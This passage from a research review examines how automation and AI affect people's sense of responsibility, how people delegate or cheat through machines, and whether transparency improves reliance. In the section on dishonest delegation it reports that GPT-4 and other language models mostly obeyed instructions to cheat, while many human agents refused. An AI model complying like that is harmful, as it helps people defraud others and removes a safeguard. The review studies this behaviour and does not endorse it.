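Both measured and felt responsibility fell when the system was better than the student and rose when the student was better. So the same user with the same authority can feel more or less responsible depending on how her skill compares with the system's.

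The second experiment, with 30 less skilled students, compared two strong systems. One had a neutral threshold, and the other showed a red light at the slightest sign of a defect, so it caught 99.6% of defective items but also flagged 65% of the good ones. Students felt much more responsible with this system than with the neutral one (4.2 against 2.3), and their measured responsibility was also higher (85% against 43%). The model had predicted 73% and 12%. A system can therefore be very good at telling cases apart and still leave the user a lot to do, if the user and the designers disagree about which mistake is worse. A bank's cut-off of 600 also reflects a judgement about which mistake is worse.

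Across the six combinations, predicted and measured responsibility correlated at 0.98, and measured and felt responsibility at 0.94. These high correlations come from only six averages, so they are little evidence of how well the model would predict any one person's feelings. The levels can also differ even when the correlation is high. Less skilled students with a strong system should have had 12% of the responsibility but took 46%, because they overestimated their own ability. Taking more responsibility made their decisions worse, and they would have scored better by ignoring the rectangle and copying the light.

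The statistical analysis suggests that felt responsibility depended more on how good students thought the system was than on how much they actually contributed. If that is right, a bank could lower its loan officers' sense of responsibility just by praising the software. The students had feedback to correct a false impression, but the officers have to rely on what the developer and their managers tell them.

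The three ratings measured contribution, not whether anyone must answer for the result. Students also answered a question closer to that, about whether "a human remains responsible" when using the system. Less skilled students gave this 4.3 for the strong system, although they rated their own contribution at 2.5. The questions differ too much to compare exactly, but people may well think that a user who contributes little still has to answer for what happens.

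### The person at the screen and the person behind her

The roofer and the branch manager see the officer's work from outside. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020), 30 pairs of engineering students did the rectangle task with a weak system and a strong one. One student made the decisions while the other sat behind them and watched. Both then rated how responsible the first student had been.

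| Who gave the rating | Weak system | Strong system |
|---|---|---|
| The student who decided | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| The student who watched | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Overall, observers did not rate the deciders' responsibility reliably higher than the deciders did themselves. Their ratings differed less between the two systems, by 1.1 points compared with 2.0 for the deciders (p < 0.01 for the difference). Observers also thought the deciders had relied only slightly more on the strong system than on the weak one, while the deciders said they had relied on it much more. When the system was strong, observers gave the deciders more responsibility than the deciders gave themselves. When it was weak, they gave them less, if anything, although Douer and Meyer had expected them to give too much.

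Deciders rated the weak system as worse than themselves, although the researchers had made the two equally good. People seem to treat a machine's errors as evidence of poor ability and their own errors as bad luck.

These observers sat a few feet away and watched every decision, whereas a manager usually sees only complaints and monthly figures. Douer and Meyer report that in an earlier study of a factory control room, managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the model could justify. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) presents that study as a proof of concept, covering only a simple automated system and one type of failure. If the pattern holds elsewhere, an officer who says "I only followed the score" may be describing her influence accurately even if her manager doesn't believe her.

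### Working with a machine instead of a colleague

The evidence so far suggests that automation makes people feel less responsible, at least when it is very good or leaves them no choice. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found what looks like the opposite. In four online studies with 1,801 participants in total, people read about a bank's two-member lending team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but were not told which member was at fault. They used sliders from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between a human employee and a teammate, which was either an AI system or a second employee. The first employee was the participant in some versions and someone else in others.

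The table gives the average share assigned to the employee. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations.

| Study | People | Paired with an AI | Paired with a colleague | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant's own share | 302 | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| 2: another person's share, serious mistake | 602 in both versions | about 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| 2: another person's share, minor mistake | | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
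| 3: participant's own share | 296 | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
| 4: another person's share | 601 in both versions | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
| 4: participant's own share | | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. People see an AI as working within limits set by others, so they conclude that the human was the one who could have questioned or changed the decision. In the second study, differences in perceived autonomy accounted statistically for about 5 of the 12 points of extra responsibility. The effect was not explained by whether people thought the AI had a mind or felt that it threatened their self-worth.

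The effect appeared in all four studies, although the researchers did not register their plans in advance. Its meaning is less clear because participants had to divide a fixed total of responsibility between the two team members. If they believed that software cannot be responsible for anything, they had to move the slider towards the human, even if they did not think her more to blame. They also could not assign any responsibility to the developer or the bank. In the first study, people paired with an AI still gave themselves slightly less than half. The safest conclusion is that people assign a machine a smaller share of the blame than they would assign a colleague.

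This is compatible with the drone experiment, and both results suggest that people look for whoever could have acted differently when assigning responsibility. Users felt less responsible when Faas and colleagues took away their options. Nyilasy and colleagues left participants' role open and paired them with a partner that seemed to have less freedom than they did, and the participants took on more responsibility. They suggest that the effect might reverse if the human had to follow a strict procedure. A bank officer whose employer describes her as the AI's teammate but lets her press only "confirm" would be a good test case.

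Ambiguity about who was at fault probably matters too. In three studies with 628 people, Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, described humans and machines that followed or broke the rules in driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whoever broke the rules, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. In one study, more blame for one went with less blame for the other. So evidence that the system scored the roofer wrongly might protect the officer better than any general belief about AI.

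### Drivers and the feeling of being in charge

In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), 746 people read about a driver whose AI assistant was either on or off, and whose car either crashed or narrowly avoided a crash. The assistant could only advise, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated responsibility from −100 to 100.

When the car crashed, people rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant was on (d = 0.54), and they rated the assistant 47 points more responsible (d = 0.95). They still held the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant. When the driver avoided the crash, people gave the assistant far more credit and rated the two about equally responsible. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference.

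Participants held a driver less responsible when an assistant informed her about danger, even though they agreed that the assistant was merely a tool. Longin and colleagues had considered the opposite result possible, since the driver would know more about the danger, but giving users better information does not automatically lead others to expect more of them.

A second study, with 194 people, described a warning device without AI. Longin and colleagues report that switching it on did not affect the driver's responsibility, and conclude that AI makes the difference. But their figures are less clear, because the driver's rating fell by 17 points, and the 95% confidence interval (about 6 to 29) excludes zero and overlaps with the interval for the AI assistant (17 to 38). Any assistant may excuse the driver a little, and calling it AI may or may not add to this.

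*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* describes a study about an accident involving a car that does much of the driving itself. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible the driver, the car and its manufacturer were. They also rated whether the driver could have taken control in time. According to a summary published by PAVE, a campaign for public education about automated vehicles, participants blamed the driver most even though they recognised that automation had made her less able to avoid the crash.

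A possible reason is that people judge a supervisor by her duties as well as her influence. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a paper on legal decisions, says such judgements may reflect authority, duties and opportunities to prevent errors, among other things. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants held the supervisor of a supervised AI or robot more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. Calling someone a supervisor may therefore lead people to blame her, regardless of what she can actually do.

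Psychologists call the feeling of causing one's actions and their effects the "sense of agency." A driver whose car steers itself may feel little agency and still accept that she must answer for a crash. *Owning what one did not make*, a theoretical paper on creative work with AI, cites an experiment in which people felt less agency in a joint task with a robot when they saw the robot as acting intentionally. The paper predicts that users who feel they have little influence over a piece of work will also feel less obliged to explain it, even though their assigned duties remain the same.

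In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, about 40 people took turns giving orders that affected another participant in the role of victim. When they chose the orders themselves, they rated their responsibility at 81% if a human carried them out and 82% if a robot did. When they only passed on someone else's orders, their average rating fell to 56%. Ignorance is unlikely to explain the drop, because the intermediaries knew what they were passing on. But 56% is still a lot of responsibility for someone who did not choose the order. An officer who can only confirm refusals is in a similar position, and she may feel bad about the roofer without being able to help him.

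### What information can do without the power to act

If the bank requires the officer to confirm every recommendation, her responsibility in Douer and Meyer's model is 0, because the recommendation alone is enough to predict what she will do. This holds whatever her screen shows, including a list of factors or a warning about the roofer's livelihood. An explanation that arrives after the decision doesn't change it either.

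If she discovers that the postcode lowered the roofer's score, she might still be able to tell him what to challenge, or report the pattern to the bank's compliance department. She then has some control over whether the problem continues, and could fairly be held responsible for keeping quiet about it. But transparency gives her this control only if somebody at the bank listens to such reports and she won't lose her job for making them.

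The bank could also be open about the officer's role, for instance by stating in the refusal letter that she signed it but could not change the result. That would be fairer to her than implying that she made the decision. But it might not protect her from blame, since people blamed drivers even when they recognised that the drivers had limited control.

When she does have the power to overrule, information can show her where to use it. Suppose that out of 100 applicants, 80 are salaried and 20 self-employed. The system is right about 95% of the salaried applicants and 70% of the self-employed ones, and the officer would be right about 80% of each. (These figures are invented.)

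| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The system, for everyone | 76 + 14 = 90 |
| The officer, for everyone | 64 + 16 = 80 |
| The system for salaried applicants, the officer for the self-employed | 76 + 16 = 92 |

To reach 92, she needs both the error rates for each group and permission to overrule the system. The bank's decisions stay at 90 if she knows the error rates but can't overrule it. If she has permission but doesn't know the error rates, she can't tell which files need her judgement, and she could easily do worse than the system if she trusted herself as much as the less skilled students did.

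## When people use opacity to avoid responsibility

An officer who may overrule the system and can look up its error rates might still prefer not to look. Suppose the bank pays her for each file she closes, and there is a "show reasons" button beside the roofer's score of 540. Clicking it is free. But if the reasons show that his postcode counted against him, she must either send the file back and lose time, or sign a refusal she knows to be unfair. If she never clicks, she can sign, collect her pay and tell herself that she had no reason to doubt the score.

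Strategic ignorance means avoiding free information because it would make a selfish choice harder to justify. An officer who does this benefits from the system's opacity, and offering her more information may not make her more willing to take responsibility for her decisions.

### Reasons not to look

*Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (Hüholt, 2026), a dissertation in behavioural economics, reviews why people avoid information. They may fear that it will threaten a belief they value, oblige them to make a sacrifice or make them feel bad. Investors, for example, check their portfolios less often when the market is down. In the experiments closest to the officer's case, one option pays the participant more but may hurt somebody else, and some participants choose not to find out whether it does. Not knowing leaves them room for excuses, which researchers call "moral wiggle room".

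Strategic ignorance appeals to an officer who would feel obliged to treat the roofer fairly if she knew the facts, and would rather avoid that obligation. An officer who cared only about her pay wouldn't need the excuse, because she would sign whatever the button revealed. One who cared only about the roofer would click to find out. Ignorance is a poor defence here because it is the officer's own fault, just as a driver without headlights is at fault for not seeing the road.

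A loan officer may also prefer opacity for reasons other than escaping blame for a refusal. *Attribution and Persuasion* (2024) models decision-makers who want others to think them skilled. If everyone can see the reasons behind an AI's advice, following it may suggest that the decision-maker did not understand the case herself. An officer who changes her mind after reading "two late payments", for example, might have to explain why she had missed them. In the model, less skilled people therefore ignore such advice even when it is right. They accept good advice more readily from an AI that gives no reasons, because following it reveals less about them, so opacity can improve decisions. This is a theoretical argument about incentives and is not based on observations of real officers.

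### Letting an AI choose between two charities

Hüholt ran two experiments, with about 5,640 participants in total, to test whether people hand moral decisions to an AI. Participants had to choose between a $5 donation that would buy a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation that would provide vitamin A supplements for seven children. The mosquito net was the default. The choice did not affect participants' pay. When the donations were real, Hüholt paid out one in ten.

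Before choosing, some participants could pass the decision to an AI, and others could pass it to another participant, whose own choice would then count. Hüholt told them almost nothing about either delegate, and people who delegated would never learn which charity received the money.

In the first experiment, with 800 people, mostly students, 17% delegated the decision when they could give it to the AI and 7% when they could give it to a person. In the second, with 4,843 people from the general population in Germany and the United States, the shares were 28% and 18%. In earlier research, people had mostly said they did not want machines to make moral decisions. They seem to mind less when they would otherwise have to decide themselves, although most people in both experiments did not delegate. In the second experiment, 41% of those who found the choice very difficult delegated it, compared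 with 17% of those who found it very easy, so indifference is unlikely to be the main reason for delegating.

The second experiment also varied whether the donation was real or hypothetical. Afterwards, all participants rated from 1 to 5 how capable an AI is of making such decisions.

| Available delegate | Donation | Delegated | Rating of AI's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Hypothetical | 25.9% | 2.63 |
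| AI | Real | 29.7% | 2.81 |
| Person | Hypothetical | 20.7% | 2.47 |
| Person | Real | 15.9% | 2.47 |

When the donation was real, people delegated more often to the AI and less often to a person. They also rated AI as more capable, but only if they could use it. Hüholt interprets this as a self-serving belief. Someone who wants to avoid a decision has a motive to think well of whoever makes it instead, and participants knew too little about the AI to have reason to doubt its ability.

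The study randomly assigned which participants faced a real donation, so the difference in ratings is unlikely to come from the groups' earlier opinions of AI. But the difference is small, at 0.18 points, and even the highest average is below the midpoint of the scale. Participants also gave their ratings after deciding, so a favourable view of the AI may have helped them justify delegating without having led them to do it.

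The reasons people gave in the first experiment fit Hüholt's interpretation. Of the 68 people who delegated to the AI, 30 wrote that it would make a better decision, though they did not know how it decided. Only 1 of the 27 who delegated to a person gave this reason. Those who chose a person more often wrote that they wanted to hand over responsibility (12 of 27, compared with 13 of the 68 who chose the AI). The AI was a neural network that Hüholt had trained on the choices of participants who decided for themselves, so it imitated the kind of people that participants were less willing to delegate to.

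### Did delegating make them feel less responsible?

Participants in the second experiment also rated, from 1 to 5, how responsible they wanted to be, how responsible they felt and how much moral obligation they felt. Hüholt averaged the three ratings.

| Available delegate | Kept the decision | Delegated it |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.13 | 3.13 |
| Person | 3.97 | 3.21 |

People who delegated rated their responsibility lower, and the gap was larger with the AI (1.00 points against 0.76). Hüholt concludes that delegation, especially to an AI, is associated with lower felt responsibility, but she leaves open which causes which. People who already feel less responsible may be more likely to delegate.

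Her figures offer a rough check, because chance determined who could use the AI. Weighting each rating by the share of people who gave it produces an average for everyone in each group:

- AI available: 0.278 × 3.13 + 0.722 × 4.13 = 3.85
- person available: 0.183 × 3.21 + 0.817 × 3.97 = 3.83

If delegating itself lowered felt responsibility by about a point, the group with the AI should have averaged roughly 0.1 points less, since about 9 more people in 100 delegated, but its average was no lower. Perhaps the offer of an AI made those who declined it feel more responsible, which would hide the effect. The simpler explanation is that the difference between delegators and others arose mostly because people who already felt less responsible, or wanted to, chose to delegate.

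Hüholt attributes part of the AI's appeal to its opacity, but neither experiment tested this. All participants received the same amount of information about the AI, and they knew just as little about how the human delegate would choose. She suggests that information about the AI might even increase delegation by making it easier to justify.

### Cheating by turning a dial

People also use other people to do what they would rather not do themselves. According to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber found that participants who could let somebody else divide money for them tended to pick the delegates who would donate least. (As its title indicates, the paper itself reports that delegating to machines can make people more cooperative, at least in a game where a whole group may lose its money if members contribute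 too little.)

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examined whether vague instructions make it easier to cheat by delegating. Participants watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by inflating the numbers. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them.

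| Who reported, and how participants instructed the machine | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Participants reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Machine: participants wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Machine: participants chose one of three sets of example reports | about 50% |
| Machine: participants set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

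In a second study, participants could choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to plausible deniability. To cheat with a rule, a participant has to write something like "if I roll a two, report a six". With the dial, she only has to ask for profit, and the machine determines how to get it.

The 15% figure needs some care because participants counted as honest only if they turned the dial all the way to accuracy, and someone who picked one of its seven settings at random would do that 14% of the time. The main result still held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the size of the reports instead. Deniability also cannot explain the whole effect. People who gave the machine written rules knew exactly what it would do, yet they cheated more than people who reported the rolls themselves, which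 suggests that delegation makes cheating easier even without opacity.

People do not always make more dishonest requests of a machine than of another person. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. About a quarter of the instructions requested some cheating, with no reliable difference between the two. When told to cheat as much as possible, about half of the human agents refused, although they would have earned more by complying, while GPT-4 and the other language models in the study mostly obeyed. An officer who asks a machine rather than a colleague to do something improper therefore loses one safeguard, the chance that the colleague will object.

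### Explaining the machine or naming the act

If vagueness about the machine makes cheating comfortable, showing people exactly what it will do should reduce cheating. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, where all 788 participants used a seven-point slider much like the dial.

Half the participants saw a table showing what the algorithm would report for ten sample rolls at whichever setting they tried. The honest total was 35 and the highest possible total was 60. The researchers also varied the labels at the ends of the slider, independently of the table. Half the participants chose between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and the other half between "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating". The averages below run from 1 (fully honest) to 7 (as much cheating as possible).

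| What the researchers varied | Version | Average setting |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the algorithm | No table | 4.09 |
| | Table showing its reports | 4.28 |
| Labels on the slider | Accuracy and profit | 4.80 |
| | Honesty and cheating | 3.56 |

The table made no reliable difference (p = 0.29), even though participants used it. Those who had it tried an average of 7.5 settings before committing to one, compared with 2.8 for the others, and they predicted the algorithm's reports more accurately. By contrast, the morally explicit labels changed the most common choice from 7 to 1, although a fifth of the people who saw them still asked for as much cheating as possible.

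Many of these participants requested false reports even after learning what the machine would do. The neutral labels left it unclear whether this was wrong. People who saw them considered a high setting more acceptable, and they rated their own honesty higher than the other group rated theirs, even though they had cheated more.

The explicit labels may have worked partly by showing participants what the researchers disapproved of. They could still be useful at a bank, where the wording of a screen also shows staff what their managers care about. The low stakes are a more serious limit. Participants could gain at most 25p by cheating, at the expense of a research budget, so the results may not carry over to decisions that put somebody out of business.

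The pattern resembles the result of Verhagen's fire experiment. Participants there took decisions back from the robot when given a description of what could happen to people, while a chart of the robot's reasoning had almost no effect. A manager might set the bank's cut-off with a slider that runs from "lower risk" to "higher volume". Engelmann and colleagues' result suggests that relabelling the "lower risk" end "refuse more people who would have repaid" would affect her choice more than adding a table of predicted approvals beside the slider.

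### Who asks for an explanation

In two further experiments, Hüholt and three co-authors let people choose whether to see an explanation. Participants read about a self-driving car that could not avoid an accident. For some, the car could hit one of two groups of pedestrians, and for others it could only damage property. All participants first gave their own decision, then saw the AI's and could click to view an explanation. The explanation was free, and declining it saved no time because everyone had to wait a minute and a half.

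Most people clicked to see an explanation. In the first experiment, with 393 participants, 85% clicked when lives were at risk and 88% when only property was. In the second, with 492, the figures were 86% and 85%. Neither difference was reliable, so moral decisions did not make people less willing in general to see explanations.

Participants expected to feel more anxious about reading the explanation when lives were at risk, but those who expected more anxiety in these cases were no less likely to click. In the first experiment, curiosity predicted clicking better than anxiety did. People also seemed to avoid explanations when the AI disagreed with them about a moral decision, but only 50 participants were in that position. Hüholt and her co-authors therefore designed the second experiment so that the AI agreed with about half the participants in each version.

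| What was at risk | Clicked when the AI agreed with them | Clicked when it disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Property | 79% | 91% |
| Lives | 85% | 87% |

The apparent avoidance did not recur. Instead, people were less likely to want an explanation when the AI agreed with them, probably because they saw little to learn from one. The data do not reliably show that this depended on what was at risk. This reduced interest is a problem for oversight even if nobody is avoiding responsibility. An officer who has already decided to refuse the roofer, and sees that the system agrees, has little reason to check whether it relied on the roofer's postcode.

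Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they wanted to understand the situation accurately and how much they wanted to defend their original judgement. Those who wanted accuracy more were more likely to click, while more defensive participants were less likely to. Hüholt's estimates imply that one extra point of defensiveness would lower a participant's chance of clicking when the AI disagreed with her from 86% to about 73%. The effect of defensiveness looked weaker when the AI agreed, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). These are associations between ratings and choices, since the study did not try to make participants defensive. Participants were also more defensive when lives were at risk (4.93 on average, against 4.50).

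### When an explanation would cost the user money

About six in seven participants asked for an explanation, which is good evidence against the idea that users generally prefer not to know. Engelmann and colleagues' participants also studied the table, even though they stood to gain from cheating. A bank that offers explanations can reasonably expect some officers to use them.

But conditions in Hüholt's experiments were about as favourable as possible. Participants considered a single unfamiliar case, nobody's life or property was at stake, and they gained nothing by staying ignorant. A loan officer with 60 files a day would spend an hour and a half on explanations if each took 90 seconds. By the hundredth file she may have lost her curiosity, and every refusal she sends back could reduce her pay. The experiments also counted clicks, which do not show how carefully anyone read.

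Strategic ignorance in the strict sense requires a person to gain from not knowing, and Hüholt's participants could not. Engelmann and colleagues' participants could gain from cheating, but their table described the algorithm's reports, not harm to another person. A closer test would pay people for each refusal they confirm, including some that rest on unfair reasons. One group would see the reasons automatically, and another could reveal them with a free click. Suppose 70% of the first group sent unfair refusals back but only 40% of the second did. Some of the second group might have been lazy or uninterested, so the researchers would need to repeat both conditions with two more groups who reviewed the same files for a flat fee. If the gap were smaller between those groups, the people paid per confirmation had been avoiding the reasons because of the money.

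Supplying information is enough only if users look at it and it changes what they do. Most people looked when looking was easy, but in the cheating experiment people looked, understood and still asked for just as many false reports. Disclosure could still help an officer who wants to decide well and lacks the facts, but it gives little protection against one who would rather not be responsible.

For her, the bank would do better to show the reasons on every refusal without requiring a click, state beside them what the refusal may mean for the applicant, and stop paying her by the file. It could also record whether she opened the full explanation before signing. She could then no longer claim she had no way of knowing about the postcode, though she might start opening the explanation without reading it.

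## Whether showing a system's goals, reasoning and uncertainty improves trust and reliance

Someone who supervises drones or ships has little reason to avoid knowing what the system is doing, unlike a loan officer paid by the file. If the system plans a route through fog or towards another vessel, she wants to find out before the vehicle sets off. She has usually trained for the job, and a map can show her much of the system's plan, so if transparency improves reliance at all, it should do so in this kind of work.

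### Three levels of information

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, proposed the model behind many of these experiments. An "agent" here is software that plans or acts, not the hired agent of principal-agent theory. The model borrows from the researcher Mica Endsley, who divided awareness of a situation into noticing its elements, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next. Chen and colleagues list what a screen must show for an operator to understand the software in a similar way:

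- Level 1 covers the system's current state, its goal and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind the proposal, including constraints such as fuel or terrain.
- Level 3 covers what the system expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain these predictions are.

Suppose an operator must send a drone to inspect a bridge, and the planning software recommends drone B although drone A is closer. This example is invented, but Chen and colleagues describe displays of each kind listed in the table.

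| Level | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| 1 | The goal ("inspect bridge"), B's proposed route as a dashed line on a map, and each drone's speed and remaining fuel |
| 2 | A large but faint icon for A, because it would arrive first but lacks the right camera, and a row of blocks showing that B's trip leaves enough fuel in reserve |
| 3 | B's expected arrival time and chance of success, a wide margin around its route to show uncertainty, and a yellow mark beside the weather report because it is several hours old |

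With Level 1 alone, she might well think the software was wrong to skip the nearest drone. Level 2 gives the software's reason for skipping it, and Level 3 shows that the plan depends on an old weather report, which she may be able to update with a phone call. The levels don't have to build on one another, and Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome.

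They want transparency to help operators accept more of the right recommendations and reject more of the wrong ones. They do not expect it to increase trust in general, since a display that reveals an unreliable system should lower trust. They also point out that someone who rejects a wrong plan may replace it with another wrong plan. This cannot happen in an experiment with only two options, but a navigator who rightly rejects one course has many others to choose from and may choose a worse one.

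### From unmanned vehicles to ships

In an encouraging early test, *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. Software recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and the software was wrong in three of the eight at every level.

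Participants performed better as transparency increased, and they rated the software as more trustworthy and easier to use. Unlike in earlier studies, transparency did not increase their workload or response times. The higher trust is harder to interpret, because the software was equally unreliable at every level of transparency. Participants may have been too suspicious at first, or they may have come to trust it more than it deserved.

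The software's mistakes also came from outside information, such as the commander's intentions. An operator who has that information can compare it with the plan. She can't make such a comparison if the software relies on a pattern nobody has noticed.

Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, tests transparency with professionals. It concerns ships that may one day steer themselves while people supervise. To learn what supervisors would need to see, van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators about how they avoid collisions, then developed the display in workshops with five navigators. *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (2023), which he co-wrote, divides the information into what the system perceives, how it reasons, what it decides and what it plans to do. These layers come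 from a model of information processing rather than from Chen and colleagues, though the two sets of layers are similar.

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret what a collision-avoidance system was doing in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The system had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much navigators could see of its decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

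Navigators understood the situation better when the system was more transparent, and their mental workload did not rise. Complex traffic generally made the task harder, but with enough transparency it no longer reduced their understanding of the system's reasoning. But they took longer to understand the system's decisions when the display included its reasoning, so van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution where time is short.

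This experiment tested understanding more than reliance. A navigator who knows why the system plans to turn to starboard is better able to overrule it, but she may still fail to do so when it is wrong.

### Accepting good advice and catching bad advice

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, measured acceptance and rejection separately. They asked 131 students to choose the better of two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per mission. The right choice depended on how soon each vehicle would arrive, how easily others could detect it and how much fuel it would use. The importance of each factor varied from mission to mission, and conditions such as rain along the route could change the figures.

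A system called the Recommender suggested one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. In the low-transparency condition, students saw only how it weighed the three criteria. In the high-transparency condition, they also saw which vehicle it rated better on each criterion, and bar charts of its calculations. Each student worked with both displays. The figures below are averages across all students, except for the third row, which is calculated from the first two.

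| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Correct decisions overall | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.52 | 4.24 |
| Time taken for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

(One of the paper's own tables prints the two acceptance rates the wrong way round.)

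With transparency, students made about four more correct decisions in every hundred, worked slightly faster and found the work a little easier. But almost all of the gain in accuracy came from accepting good advice, and students were no better at catching bad advice.

In 20 practice missions without the Recommender, students had chosen correctly about 83% of the time, taking around 14 seconds. The low-transparency Recommender therefore saved them time but doesn't seem to have made them more accurate. This comparison is rough because students were still learning the task during practice.

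The researchers used signal detection theory to separate how well people tell right advice from wrong and how inclined they are to agree. The first measure, d′, is

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Applied to the averages in the table, this gives:

- low transparency: z(0.86) − z(0.28) = 1.08 + 0.58 = 1.66
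- high transparency: z(0.91) − z(0.27) = 1.34 + 0.61 = 1.95

Tatasciore and colleagues calculated d′, a measure of how well someone tells good advice from bad, for each student, and the average rose from 1.81 to 2.15. Students also became more inclined to agree with the advice. If that inclination had stayed the same, an equal improvement in d′ would have led them to accept about 89% of right recommendations and reject 77% of wrong ones. They would have made almost the same number of mistakes overall, but would have accepted fewer wrong recommendations. This matters if accepting a wrong recommendation could sink a ship and rejecting a right one would only delay it.

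### Telling people how sure the system is

About half the students also saw a confidence rating for each piece of the Recommender's advice. They knew that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%, and these figures were accurate. Students used the ratings, but this did not improve their decisions overall.

| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 87% | 91% |
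| Wrong recommendations rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Correct decisions overall (calculated) | 82% | 88% |
| Correct decisions if they had always agreed | 60% | 90% |

Checking the Recommender's less confident advice helped the students. When it was highly confident, they would have done slightly better by agreeing every time, yet they also accepted more of its rare mistakes. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier study in which McGuirl and Sarter showed pilots how confident a system was in its advice about ice forming on an aircraft. These pilots were less likely to follow bad advice than pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability, but many rejected all low-confidence advice, including the advice that was right.

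Stating uncertainty about particular facts may be more useful than stating a general level of confidence. From a warning such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect the vehicle's speed", an operator can see what to check. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, adding such warnings to a transparent display in experiments had benefits, including an increase in correct acceptances.

The way a probability is displayed also affects how people interpret it. Chen and colleagues point out that an increase from 95% to 99% looks small, but expressed as odds it goes from 19:1 to 99:1. They recommend ranges or graphics instead of bare probabilities. For military displays, they recommend showing the chance of success rather than failure, because people take greater risks when trying to avoid a loss. That advice might make choices more cautious, but it also shows that a display can influence a decision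 without adding any information. Someone who reads "90% chance of success" may not think of the people who would be hurt in the other 10% of cases.

### How large and how consistent the benefits are

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) provides the newest pooled evidence, combining six experiments that used versions of the same vehicle task. On average, people given high transparency accepted more correct recommendations, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the system more. But they did not reject more wrong recommendations, and they were more inclined to agree with the system. The pattern is the same as in the 2024 experiment.

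The benefit of transparency is less consistent than the average suggests. The 2025 paper reports two new experiments, and neither found a statistically reliable improvement in people's overall ability to tell good advice from bad. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Bhaskara and others in which transparency made people worse at this. All six pooled experiments come from overlapping research teams and use one kind of task, so they provide little evidence of how far the benefits extend to other work.

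Reviews that cover more tasks disagree somewhat. van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 studies from safety-critical fields. Tatasciore and colleagues cite this among several reviews that link transparency to more accurate use of automation, typically without making people slower or their work harder. Rajabiyazdi considers such narrative reviews inadequate. Her *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined the results of ten studies statistically and did not find enough evidence to conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Ten studies with different displays and tasks may be too few and too varied to reveal an effect, so this result does not show that transparency has none. But it is a good reason not to assume that a benefit found with one display will appear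 with another.

### Why a display might help operators more

Practice seems to be part of the explanation. In the second of the 2025 experiments, students completed three blocks of 50 missions. In the first block, students with high transparency were no better at judging advice than those with low transparency. In the third block, those with high transparency were better by 0.60 standard deviations. The comparison is between separate groups totalling only 58 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result suggests that people must learn how to use a detailed display. Professionals who use the same display every day have far more time to learn it.

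Plans are also easier to check than many predictions. An operator can see on a map that a route crosses a no-fly zone, but a loan officer has no similar way to check a score of 540.

The display in the vehicle experiments made the Recommender's errors visible too. If the Recommender had overlooked rain on a route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the bar chart. If it had miscalculated the rain's effect, the number on the chart was wrong. A bank could similarly list the facts behind the score next to those in the applicant's file, so the officer would notice if the system had recorded the roofer as unemployed.

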